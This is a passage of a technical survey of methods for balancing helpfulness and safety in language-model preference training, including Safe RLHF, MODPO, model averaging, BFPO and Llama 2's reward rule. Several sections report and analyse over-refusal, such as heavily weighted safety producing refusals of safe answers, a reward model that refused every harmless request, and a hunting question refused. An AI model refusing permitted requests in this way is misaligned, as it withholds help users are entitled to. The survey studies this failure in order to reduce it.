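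They also tested the method on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the safety limit and earned a higher average reward than the standard version, which ended up less safe. However, they chose large step sizes to make standard training unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one in the original Safe RLHF experiments, and the step size for λ was at least twelve times as large. The experiment shows that the optimistic method is more stable with large step sizes, but Safe RLHF may be stable enough with smaller ones.

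Another option is to stop moving the price. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit:

average reward − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0)

In the four-response example, any fixed λ above about 0.48 gives exactly the constrained policy in the table, because the penalty disappears once the policy meets the limit. A developer therefore only needs to set λ high enough. Human evaluators preferred a model trained with such a penalty in about 60% of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the researchers had also replaced the cost model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed penalty. Their limit still applies to the average response.

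### Safe RLHF for images

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that answer questions about images. An innocent-looking question can be dangerous when it comes with a certain picture, so they built BeaverTails-V, a dataset in which the image affects how harmful the request is. It has separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, and harm is graded as minor, moderate or severe. The cost model is trained with the same kind of loss as before, with an adjustable weight on the classification terms.

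Reusing the old training method's ordinary updates of λ could make the model collapse, so the researchers put a ceiling on λ, which they call a "budget bound". In their training run, the starting model was over the safety limit, and λ quickly hit the ceiling. It stayed there while the model became safer, oscillated as the average cost hovered near the limit, and finally declined to zero, when the model met the limit without any penalty. The ceiling adds stability, but it also prevents λ from continuing to rise if the model remains unsafe.

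Ji and colleagues report improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. They measured performance by how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, so these figures don't show how many harmful answers remain. On the BeaverTails-V test, starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B, Safe RLHF-V won 58% of comparisons on safety and 77% on helpfulness. The same starting model trained with PPO on safety alone won 96% on safety. The constrained model balanced the two objectives better than models that improved on one and got worse on the other, but it was far from the safest available.

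### Limiting something other than the average

Han limits rates instead of average costs. One limit applies to how often a model gives real help with harmful requests, the other to how often it refuses harmless ones, and each has its own λ. This can produce a noticeably different model. In the four-response example, a 10% limit on unsafe responses gives A a probability of 79% and B, the refusal, 11%. When the average cost was limited to −1, about as many responses were unsafe, but the model refused 26% of the time because the refusal's especially low cost brought down the average. Under a limit on the rate, A and B count as equally safe, so choosing the refusal over A does nothing more to meet the limit.

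Rates are easy to understand, but enforcing a limit on one requires a scorer that estimates it accurately. A scorer can rank responses well and still give an average that is too high or too low. If it overstates the rate by b, a limit of ε steers the model towards a true rate of ε − b. Han used an open language model as the scorer, and it estimated the refusal rate on harmless requests at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. With the limit set at 10%, the penalty on refusals kept rising even though the model being trained hardly refused anything, and the pressure against refusing undermined the limit on harm. In another test, scores that were too low caused λ to fall to zero, which switched the constraint off.

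The second failure was in the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and compares each with the group's average. The standard version then divides these differences by their standard deviation. On harmful prompts, the penalty multiplied every difference by 1 + λ, and the division cancelled this factor. The penalty weight λ could therefore rise without affecting the policy.

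Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled responses and changed the calculation so that λ had an effect. On 1,037 adversarial prompts, the average rate of harmful responses was 8.9% with standard GRPO, 7.6% with the constrained version using uncorrected scores, and 4.8% with both changes. The model refused no more than 2% of 400 harmless requests. The policy had only 2 billion parameters, but the two failures come from the arithmetic of the method and could affect larger models. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a related constrained version of GRPO to models that control robots.

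Another variant targets rare but severe harm, which an average can hide. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of costs under the new policy with the distribution under the reference model. Ideally, the new policy's cost would be lower at every point in the ranking from its safest responses to its most harmful. The paper's practical constraint is looser. It adds up the improvements across the ranking and requires the total to reach a set amount, but it doesn't subtract the places where the new policy is worse. A policy could therefore meet the constraint by making most responses much safer while its most harmful responses got worse. Developers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to the most harmful responses.

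In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model used in training classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, and five of the seven versions of this method had a higher share. GPT-4o-mini also compared the models' responses on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. One version that gave more weight to severe harm beat Safe RLHF in 30% of comparisons and lost in 21%, with the rest tied. The version that weighted all costs equally did slightly worse than Safe RLHF, winning 38% of comparisons and losing 40%.

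### A method with convergence proofs

Dai and colleagues tested their training procedure in experiments but did not prove that it reaches the best feasible policy. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide proofs for two related methods. These methods treat a conversation as a process that can continue indefinitely, with later steps counting for less, and do not use learned reward and cost models.

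Their first method collects human judgements of the policy's behaviour throughout training. For every state and every possible action, it samples one continuation that begins with that action and another that begins with an action the policy chooses. Several evaluators say which is more helpful and which is more harmless. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the method can invert its formula to calculate the difference in value between the two continuations from the share of evaluators who prefer one of them. Evaluators also judge whether single continuations are harmless enough, which shows whether the policy meets its limit. The method then updates the policy and λ.

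After T rounds with M evaluators per question and continuations of length H, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation of the limit are both at most on the order of

1/√T + L · √(log M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ)

The first term shrinks with more training and the second with more evaluators. L measures how sensitive the recovered values are to errors in the observed preferences. The third term comes from cutting off a potentially endless conversation. It shrinks quickly as H grows because γ, the factor that discounts each later step, is below 1. The proof assumes that at least one policy meets the limit by some margin.

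The second method makes a small random change to the policy, asks people to compare the old and new behaviour, and uses their answers to estimate which direction to move in. This avoids asking about every state and action, but the method converges more slowly. The first term in its convergence bound is proportional to 1/T^(1/4) and also grows with the number of states and actions.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated problem with 10 states and 4 actions, using simulated human judgements. The first method did almost as well with 64 evaluators per question as with 256. But even in this tiny problem, it requires questions about 40 combinations of state and action in every round. In a language model, every possible stretch of text is a separate state, so nobody could collect the comparisons the first method needs. The second method needs fewer comparisons per round, but its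 error bound becomes useless with so many states. Both proofs concern the average over all rounds of training, so they don't show whether the final policy, the one a developer would deploy, meets the limit.

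## Weighting the objectives and letting users choose

A constrained method applies one developer's chosen limit to every user. But people disagree about how cautious an assistant should be, and a toxicology laboratory may reasonably want franker answers than a school does. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé and colleagues argue that settling the trade-off before training shifts the decision to engineers and makes it harder for anyone else to see. They prefer to train a range of models, examine how each behaves, and then choose. The models worth offering lie on the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another.

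Choosing the balance after training is also practical, because the right limit depends on the model and is hard to set in advance. Developers who have to search for a good setting anyway may as well compare several finished models.

### The weighted-sum objective

Most researchers build the front by adding the objectives together. Let w be the share given to helpfulness, and let s(x, y) be a safety score that is higher for safer responses, such as the cost with its sign reversed. The policy should then maximise the average of

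w · r(x, y) + (1 − w) · s(x, y)

minus the usual penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). With more than two objectives, each has its own share, and the shares add up to 1. Weighted reinforcement learning trains a separate model on this objective, usually with PPO, for every value of w that someone might want.

In theory, each value of w between 0 and 1 gives a model on the front. If another model were safer, just as helpful and no further from the reference model, its weighted total would be higher, so the first model would not have maximized that total.

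The previous section multiplied the cost c by λ instead of giving each objective a share. Dividing r − λc by 1 + λ converts λ to shares, with helpfulness getting 1/(1 + λ). But β must also be divided by 1 + λ, or the KL penalty becomes relatively stronger and the policy stays closer to the reference model. A weight therefore means little without its β. In the four-response example with β = 1, setting λ = 1 leaves 12% of responses unsafe, while equal shares leave 27% unsafe.

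### Two fixed weights on four responses

A fixed weight amounts to holding λ still, whatever the average cost turns out to be. With β = 1, the closed form gives these policies for a moderate price and a high one:

| Response | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, safe and helpful | 64% | 27% |
| B, refusal | 24% | 73% |
| C, harmful and detailed | 9% | below 0.1% |
| D, harmful and poor | 3% | below 0.1% |
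| Unsafe in total (C or D) | 12% | below 0.1% |

The moderate penalty does fairly well. The high penalty almost eliminates unsafe responses, but the model refuses nearly three-quarters of the time, even though A was a safe answer.

This happens because the cost is graded, so the refusal gets credit for being even further from harm than A. The odds of B against A are exp(λ − 2), so each additional point of λ multiplies them by about 2.7, and refusal becomes the more likely response once λ passes 2. The probability of A, the best answer, peaks at about 65% when λ is near 1.08 and falls as λ increases further.

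A cost that recorded only "safe" or "unsafe" would not have this effect, because A would stay 7.4 times as likely as B however heavily the cost was weighted. But in Safe RLHF, an ordinary safety classifier worked much less well as the cost, so developers have a reason to keep a graded one. One compromise would be to penalize only cost above zero, which still separates bad responses from worse ones but gives no credit for refusing when a safe answer exists.

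### Deriving MODPO

Training a new model with PPO for every weight is expensive. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, aims at the same optimum with a loss like DPO's. The derivation starts from the closed form for the combined score:

w · r(x, y) + (1 − w) · s(x, y) = β log(π_best(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

To remove Z(x), first solve for the helpfulness reward alone:

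r(x, y) = (β/w) log(π_best(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − ((1 − w)/w) · s(x, y) + (β/w) log Z(x)

Now take a dataset of helpfulness pairs. As in DPO, the Z(x) term cancels from the difference between the two rewards in each pair. Replacing π_best with the policy in training gives the MODPO loss, the average over helpfulness pairs of

−log σ( (β/w)[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))] − ((1 − w)/w)[s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)] )

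With w = 1 this is plain DPO. For smaller w, the last term, called the margin, accounts for safety. If the more helpful response is also safer, the policy has to favour it more strongly than DPO requires. If it is less safe, the policy can favour it less, or even favour the other response.

In the example, C's reward is 1 point higher than A's, so 73% of annotators should call C more helpful. C's safety score is 3 points lower, so with w = 1/2 and β = 1 the margin term adds 3 inside σ. The loss fits the labels best when the whole expression inside σ equals 1, which requires C's log-ratio to be 1 lower than A's. The policy therefore makes A 2.7 times as likely as C, although it trained on labels that mostly favour C. The weighted sum gives the same answer directly, since half of +1 plus half of −3 is −1.

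MODPO avoids reinforcement learning, but it still needs a reward model to compute the margin. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues first trained a language model with DPO on the harmlessness pairs and used its implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), as the safety score. This language model was also the w = 0 end of the front. They tried swapping the roles of the two datasets and replacing the implied reward with a conventional reward model, and no version was clearly best.

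The method doesn't need real preference labels if scorers are available for all the objectives. Developers can label pairs at random and put every objective in the margin. The random labels add no information about quality, but they still let Z(x) cancel.

### Weighting two DPO losses

Developers with two preference datasets can skip the separate scorer and simply add two DPO losses:

w · (DPO loss on helpfulness pairs) + (1 − w) · (DPO loss on safety pairs)

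This resembles the weighted-sum objective, but it averages the labels instead of the scores. Suppose both datasets compare C with A. About 73% of annotators find C more helpful, and only 5% find it safer. With equal weights and β = 1, the loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference for C is halfway between these figures, at 39%. That makes A about 1.6 times as likely as C, compared with 2.7 times under the weighted sum.

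The gap widens as the harm gets worse. The share of annotators who find C safer can't fall below zero, so equal loss weights would never make A more than about 1.7 times as likely as C, even if C described how to start an epidemic. Loss weighting depends on how many people object to a response, so once nearly everyone does, making the response more harmful barely changes its probability. Under the weighted sum, a lower safety score always reduces C's probability further.

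### Averaging trained models

*Rewarded soups* takes another route to a cheap front. Developers train one model for each objective, all from the same starting model, and then average the parameters:

θ(w) = w · θ_helpful + (1 − w) · θ_safe

Two training runs are enough for every value of w, and running the merged model takes no more compute than running one of the two original models. Ramé and colleagues' working hypotheses are that the averaged model scores at least as well on each objective as the same average of the two original scores, and that the averaged models form the Pareto front.

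Tests of these ideas included summarization with LLaMA-7B. The front from averaging was close to that from weighted reinforcement learning, slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340, where lower is better) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). But the summarization scorers rewarded completeness and factual accuracy, which conflict much less than helpfulness and safety do on a dangerous request.

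Averaging works best when the fine-tuned models stay close together, so they need a shared, well-trained starting point. Ramé and colleagues prove that their hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters with aligned directions of curvature. The weighted optimum is exactly the weighted average of the two peaks if the two rewards curve by the same amount in every direction, but can differ from it otherwise.

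Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a small counterexample with two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The rewards peak at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so equal averaging gives (2, 0). The true optimum for equal weights is (2, −0.6), because r₂ falls off four times as steeply as r₁ in the y direction, which moves the optimum towards r₂'s peak. The point (2, 0) is also not on the Pareto front, because (1.6, −0.26) is better on both rewards. It scores about −1.95 on r₁ and −4.15 on r₂, while (2, 0) scores −2 and −5.

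Their remedy is to train the ingredient models on mixtures of the rewards. In the example, one model uses a 60:40 mixture and the other 40:60, and their average is about (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly right. Averaging is more accurate here because the ingredient models start closer to the compromises that users will ask for.

The closed form also shows what developers should combine instead of parameters. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the fact that the weighted optimum is a weighted product of the single-objective policies:

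π_w(y|x) ∝ π_helpful(y|x)^w · π_safe(y|x)^(1−w)

In the four-response example, the helpfulness-only policy gives response A 24% of the time and the cost-only policy gives it 26%. Their equally weighted product gives A 46% of the time, because A is the only response that is reasonably likely under both policies.

Averaging parameters gives exactly this product when the models differ only in a final linear layer, because averaging the parameters then also averages the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Shi and colleagues prove that no such guarantee holds for networks in general. Their method combines the models' predictions at each token, which only approximates the product over whole responses and requires running every model at once. On BeaverTails data, it generally performed better than parameter averaging and slightly worse than MODPO.

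### MODPO on BeaverTails

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs. Starting from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, they trained models at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with β at 0.1 and at 0.5. They compared MODPO with weighted reinforcement learning, DPO loss weighting and "DPO soups", which average the parameters of two DPO models.

To score the models fairly, the MODPO paper relabelled the data with the published BeaverTails reward and cost models, then used those same models as judges. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of weighted reinforcement learning and consistently better than those of DPO soups and loss weighting. Its advantage over reinforcement learning was larger at β = 0.5, but at that setting it also moved slightly further from the reference model.

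MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because harmlessness "can be trivially achieved by refusing to reply". A policy that learns from its own samples can find refusals easily but needs more exploration to find helpful answers. If they are right, some of reinforcement learning's lead on harmlessness came from the same kind of refusals that a heavy weight produces in the four-response example.

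The researchers then trained on the original human labels and had GPT-3.5 judge helpfulness and GPT-4 judge harmlessness. MODPO's front was again better than reinforcement learning's. No humans judged the responses. The results are reported as scores and win rates, so they don't show how many harmful responses remained at any weight.

Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with weighted reinforcement learning. Training models for all six weights took about 24 hours with MODPO and 83 with weighted reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues divided the GPU hours for the margin model among all six models, which is fair when developers want many models. Developers who want only one would save less unless they already have a suitable margin model.

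*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) used MODPO to train a single safety-first model, instead of a front, from each of four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers set the weights to 0.01 for helpfulness and 0.99 for safety, and automated scorers supplied all the labels. On adversarial prompts, safety scores improved by 41.2% on average and helpfulness scores fell by 9.4%. On harmless prompts, helpfulness fell by 4.1%. The safety gain looks larger than it would in practice, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the models on harmful answers to remove their existing safety training.

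They also ran MODPO on about 70,000 human-labelled examples. On adversarial prompts, their own models were 17.1% safer and 6.75% less helpful than the MODPO models, and used as little as one-eleventh of the data.

Weights this lopsided cause a problem in the MODPO loss, because dividing by w = 0.01 multiplies everything inside σ by 100. Saha and colleagues dropped the division to avoid very large updates. By the derivation above, if nothing else in the loss changes, the optimum then corresponds to weights of 1 and 0.99 instead of 0.01 and 0.99. Their models may therefore have trained with nearly equal weights, which would help explain why they stayed fairly helpful.

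### Models that take the weights as an input

Both MODPO and weighted reinforcement learning need a new training run for each weight. Recent methods train one model that reads the weights from its prompt. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this controllability, meaning that behaviour changes systematically with the user's stated preference, and contrasts it with alignment to one fixed preference.

The weights can have too little effect on such a model's responses. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that responses written under different weights often had similar scores. Their method, MI-EPO, draws random weights, adds them to the prompt and samples two responses. A reward model for each objective picks the better response, and the policy trains on the weighted sum of the resulting DPO losses. A further term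 lowers each response's probability under a different, randomly drawn set of weights. This increases the mutual information between responses and weights, which measures how much a response reveals about the weights that produced it.

The safety test of MI-EPO used Alpaca-7B and 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. Its main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of score combinations that at least one model or setting matches or beats.

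| Method | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Match to stated weights (higher is better) | Spread of scores under the same weights (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 1.19 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| MO-ODPO (MI-EPO without the added term) | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MI-EPO | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.29 |

The added term clearly helped on this task. The gain was smaller with Qwen3-8B on general assistant dialogues, where the term raised hypervolume from 1.68 to 1.98. With humour as a third objective, the gain was larger again, and hypervolume rose from 3.12 to 5.84.

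MI-EPO also has the same problem as weighted DPO losses, but more severely. Its labels record only which response scored higher, so a slight advantage in helpfulness counts as much as a large disadvantage in safety. With equal weights, the DPO part of the loss favours neither C nor A.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) avoids this by training directly on the weighted scores with PPO. Its method, MAESTRO, puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each request. The main innovation is how it picks the weights for training. Drawing them mostly from the middle of the range worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humour and helpfulness, and developers can't know in advance which distribution will suit their objectives. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting the distribution towards weights on which the current model scores poorly.

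On BeaverTails, with LLaMA-2-7B, MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours to cover the whole range of weights. Rewarded soups took 18.53, and weighted reinforcement learning took 101.94 to train eleven separate models, or about 9.3 hours per model. MAESTRO therefore produced the whole front in roughly the GPU time that weighted reinforcement learning needed for one point. Its front was also better than those of the other single-model methods and matched or beat that of weighted reinforcement learning. MAESTRO stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models not used in training.

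In one of their examples, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun, and the model's reply depends on the weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it says it can't answer. Hunting is legal in many places, so the last reply is an over-refusal. Most users would probably want the middle one.

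All these methods train the model that users will talk to. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MetaAligner* that developers must repeat this work for every new model. *MetaAligner* instead trains a separate model to rewrite other models' answers, including those of closed systems such as GPT-3.5. Users describe their objectives in words, which makes new ones easy to add, but users can't specify how much each objective should count.

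### Who should set the weight on safety

The argument for user choice is strongest when the user bears the consequences. Preferring jokes to thoroughness affects nobody else, but setting the weight on safety to zero may endanger other people. In the four-response example, that setting gives unsafe answers 73% of the time. A MAESTRO model accepts any weights in its prompt, so an operator who lets users write that part of the prompt also lets them set the weight on harmlessness to zero.

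Shi and colleagues found that they could give the safety model a negative weight when combining models, which steers the combination away from what safety training had taught. As they lowered that weight from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the system gave enthusiastic advice on arson. They did not need to train a harmful model, because the safety model contained enough information about harm to be used in reverse.

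Ramé and colleagues worry about a different danger, that personalised models will reinforce people's biases, and they endorse "personalization within bounds". An operator could apply the same idea to harm by testing the models along the front and offering users only those that are safe enough. The operator would first have to decide how much harm is acceptable and then measure every model against that level, as a constrained method requires from the start.

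## One combined ranking or score for both objectives

Most people want a safe answer to be as helpful as possible, but would rather a dangerous answer had less detail. A weighted sum does not reflect this preference, because an extra point of helpfulness adds the same amount to the total for a cake recipe as for instructions for making a nerve agent.

No weights can express this, because the value of helpfulness depends on whether the response is safe. A single weight also has to suit every prompt, but the range of weights that work differs between prompts. In the four-response example, the safe, helpful answer (A) outscores both the harmful instructions (C) and the refusal (B) only when the weight λ on cost is between one third and 2.

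Alternatively, developers can weigh helpfulness against safety for each response. They decide how a safe refusal compares with a detailed harmful answer, build that judgment into a single ranking or score, and train the model on it.

### Pooling the two kinds of pairs

The simplest way to get a single ranking is to pool helpfulness and safety pairs and train on them with DPO. The preferred response is the more helpful one in the helpfulness pairs and the safer one in the safety pairs. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that this amounts to adding two DPO losses, each weighted by its dataset's share of the pooled data.

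Pooling also causes a problem when the two datasets contain different prompts, as they usually do. Helpfulness data include few dangerous requests, while safety data consist mostly of them. The pooled data may therefore contain no pairs in which a safe, useful answer to a dangerous request is preferred to a bare refusal. If the prompt in the four-response example appeared only in the safety data, the ideal policy for it would be the cost-only one, which refuses 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this shortcut learning, because the model can fit the safety pairs by giving a stock refusal.

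In real networks, training on some prompts affects responses to others, so combining the two objectives can also make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral-7B on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. The resulting model gave harmless responses to only 39.71% of test prompts designed to draw out harmful text, compared with 62.94% for a model trained on helpfulness data alone. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, it gave harmless responses to 4%.

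*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a policy trained with a single reward model, whose data combined human safety comparisons with a much larger set of helpfulness comparisons. The policy got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Safety comparisons were only 1% of the reward model's data, but they contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The researchers had to add examples of bad refusals by hand before the policy would answer anything.

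Both teams ended up with a balance that they had not chosen and could not have read off the proportions of the mix.

### Ranking four kinds of response

Bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO), Zhang and colleagues' method, keeps DPO's supervised training but changes the preference the model learns from each pair. It needs a helpfulness comparison for each pair and a safety label for each response. The method is meant to rank safe and helpful responses first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then harmful and unhelpful ones. Harmful but helpful responses rank last because detailed harmful answers can do the most damage.

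To turn the ranking into numbers, let S(y) be 1 if a response is safe and 0 if it is not. Write y_h for the more helpful response in a pair and y_l for the less helpful one. The label is

(3/2) · S(y_h) − (1/2) · S(y_l) − α

It estimates how much better y_h is than y_l once safety counts as well. A negative label means that the less helpful response is better overall. With the shift α at 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, the labels are:

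| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Label | With α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | 1.5 − α | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 − α | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −α | −0.5 |
| Harmful | Safe | −0.5 − α | −1 |

Any α between 0 and 1 gives all four labels the right sign. Without the shift, a pair of harmful responses would have a label of zero, so training would not favour the less detailed one. The last row reverses the helpfulness judgement, much as SafeDPO does by swapping the two responses.

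### The squared loss

As in DPO, the best policy's log-ratios, log(π/π_ref), for two responses differ by the gap between their rewards divided by β. BFPO uses the label as its estimate of that gap and minimises the average of

( log[π(y_h|x)/π_ref(y_h|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − label/β )²

The DPO loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the responses grows, while the squared loss is lowest at a particular gap and rises on either side of it. IPO, an earlier method, also uses a squared loss but has the same target gap for every pair.

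BFPO needs no reward model or sampling during training. Zhang and colleagues count every response in the helpfulness dataset as safe, so all its pairs have a label of 0.5. Each training step uses batches of equal size from the helpfulness and safety datasets, which stops the larger dataset from dominating.

### BFPO on four responses

In the four-response example, C is the most helpful response, followed by A, then the poor harmful advice (D), then the refusal (B). With α = 0.5, the six possible pairs have these labels:

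- A against B: 0.5
- A against D: 1
- C against A, C against B, and D against B: −1
- C against D: −0.5

No set of scores fits all six pairs. For example, A and B should each score 1 higher than D, which would make them equal, but A should also score 0.5 higher than B. If every pair is equally common, minimizing the squared loss gives each response its average target margin over all four responses, counting 0 for itself. A's score is therefore (0.5 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.625, and the other scores are 0.375 for B, −0.375 for D and −0.625 for C. With β = 1, taking exponentials of these scores and rescaling gives the middle column below.

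| Response | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe and helpful | 46% | 41% | 35% |
| B, refusal | 24% | 32% | 41% |
| C, harmful and detailed | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| D, harmful and poor | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| Unsafe in total (C or D) | 30% | 27% | 24% |

At α = 0.5, the policy follows the intended ranking exactly. It gives unsafe responses 27% of the time, the same as with an equally weighted sum, but fewer of them are the detailed instructions (12% compared with 17%).

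In the other two columns, the ranking is wrong even though every label still has the right sign. α penalizes the more helpful response in each pair. Detailed harmful instructions become more likely than poor ones when α is too low, and refusing becomes more likely than giving the safe, helpful answer when it is too high. The developer still has to choose α, and changing it has much the same effect as changing a weight.

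### The reward behind the labels

Zhang and colleagues prove that BFPO is equivalent to RLHF with a particular reward. Let p(y) be the probability that y is more helpful than a randomly drawn response to the same prompt, and let E be the share of responses that are safe. The reward is

g(y) = (S(y) + E − 2α) · (p(y) + 1/2)

With α = 0.5, the first factor is E for a safe response and E − 1 for a harmful one. E is positive and E − 1 is negative, so greater helpfulness raises the reward of a safe response and lowers the reward of a harmful one, which a sum can't do. In the example, the formula gives rewards of 0.56 for A, 0.31 for B, −0.44 for D and −0.69 for C (counting a tie as half a win), which lead to exactly the policy above.

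Without the shift (α = 0), the first factor is positive for harmful responses too, so more detailed harmful instructions earn more reward. If more than half of the responses are safe, the most helpful harmful response can outscore the least helpful safe one.

### How much the equivalence covers

The proof relies on some strong assumptions. It assumes that the policy being trained generates the pairs, whereas BFPO normally trains on a fixed dataset. It also treats the average squared label as a constant and drops it, although that average changes with the policy that generates the pairs. With a fixed dataset the average is constant, but p and E then describe the collected responses rather than the model's own.

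Another step assumes that whether y is more helpful than another response is independent of whether that other response is safe. On dangerous prompts the two are probably related, because a harmful answer often follows the request more closely and is harder to beat on helpfulness. This problem does not show up in the four-response example because its safe and harmful responses alternate in order of helpfulness. If D were more helpful than A, the squared loss and the reward formula would still give the same ranking, but they would no longer be equivalent. The squared loss would put A ahead of B by 0.25, while the reward formula would put it ahead by only 0.125.

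The reward is a choice, which Zhang and colleagues call a hypothesis. They argue that earlier methods combined their scores in roughly this way, which is hard to reconcile with Safe RLHF, because it adds its scores. They also argue that maximising a product has the same effect as maximising the smaller of the two scores. This isn't true in general. For example, scores of 0.4 and 1 have a larger product than two scores of 0.5, but a lower minimum.

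Even a complete proof would show only that BFPO finds the best compromise between this reward and staying close to the reference model, and would not guarantee a limit on harm. In the example, the resulting model responds unsafely 27% of the time at β = 1 and less than 0.01% of the time at β = 0.1. As with a fixed weight, developers can find a safe enough β only by testing.

### BFPO on Mistral-7B

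The main experiment used the pooled data described above. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's on ordinary instructions, with a correction for length. The last column gives the share of responses to four sets of prompts that an automated classifier labeled harmless.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.94% |
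| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91% |
| DPO, mixed data | 14.71 | 39.71% |
| IPO, mixed data | 13.15 | 89.76% |
| Reinforcement learning on combined rewards | 10.83 | 64.88% |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.24% |

BFPO was almost as safe as the safety-only model, and its win rate on AlpacaEval was three times as high. It was slightly less helpful than mixed DPO but far safer. Its overall safety score was comparable to those of Beaver-v3 and Llama 2 on the same benchmark. Preference training took about six hours on four A100 GPUs.

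The gap between BFPO and mixed DPO is larger than the ranking's contribution. IPO trained on the same mixture without ranking the four kinds of response, and it scored 89.76% on safety. A squared loss alone can therefore produce most of the improvement over DPO. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the shift and the balanced batches, BFPO was about as safe as IPO (88.76%) and more helpful (15.59). The comparison with the reinforcement learning baseline is also weak evidence for the ranking. That baseline used one public reward model for both aims, and the researchers suspect that the model's scores didn't separate good responses from bad ones clearly enough.

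Raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 in the real model increased the share of harmless responses from 87.39% to 96.66% and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 13.61 to 7.21. These changes are in the direction that the toy example predicts. The results are somewhat noisy, since a run with no shift was safer than the run at α = 0.1.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied BFPO to Zephyr-7B-beta, which had already had preference training, using 1,500 prompts that had led it to give harmful answers. Ten minutes of training raised its share of harmless responses from 62.94% to 88.79% and also raised its AlpacaEval score. DPO reached 74.39% harmless responses on the same data. However, the same classifier labelled the training responses and scored the results, so the model may have learned some of the classifier's mistakes. Neither experiment measured over-refusal directly. AlpacaEval contains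 ordinary instructions, and a model could do well on it while refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta's developers combined the objectives with a rule. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each giving a score between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a response is

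- the safety score, if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe responses or if the safety score is below 0.15
- the helpfulness score, otherwise

They then rescale the result and subtract a KL penalty.

The rule is easy to understand, but it only partly makes helpfulness depend on safety. On tagged prompts, the helpfulness score has no effect, even in a choice between two safe answers. The safety score does reflect quality to some extent, because 10% of the safety model's training data came from helpfulness comparisons. *Llama 2* reports that including this data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

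On untagged prompts, only the threshold determines whether a response counts as safe enough. In Meta's tests, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but these made up only 55% of all unsafe responses. The other 45% would pass, and on untagged prompts the policy would earn more reward by making them more helpful.

The switch can also rank an unsafe response above a safe one. For example, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, while a safe refusal above the threshold receives its helpfulness score, which might be 0.05. Because the two scores come from different models, nothing ensures that every response above the threshold receives a higher reward than every response below it.

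### Rules that produce a ranking

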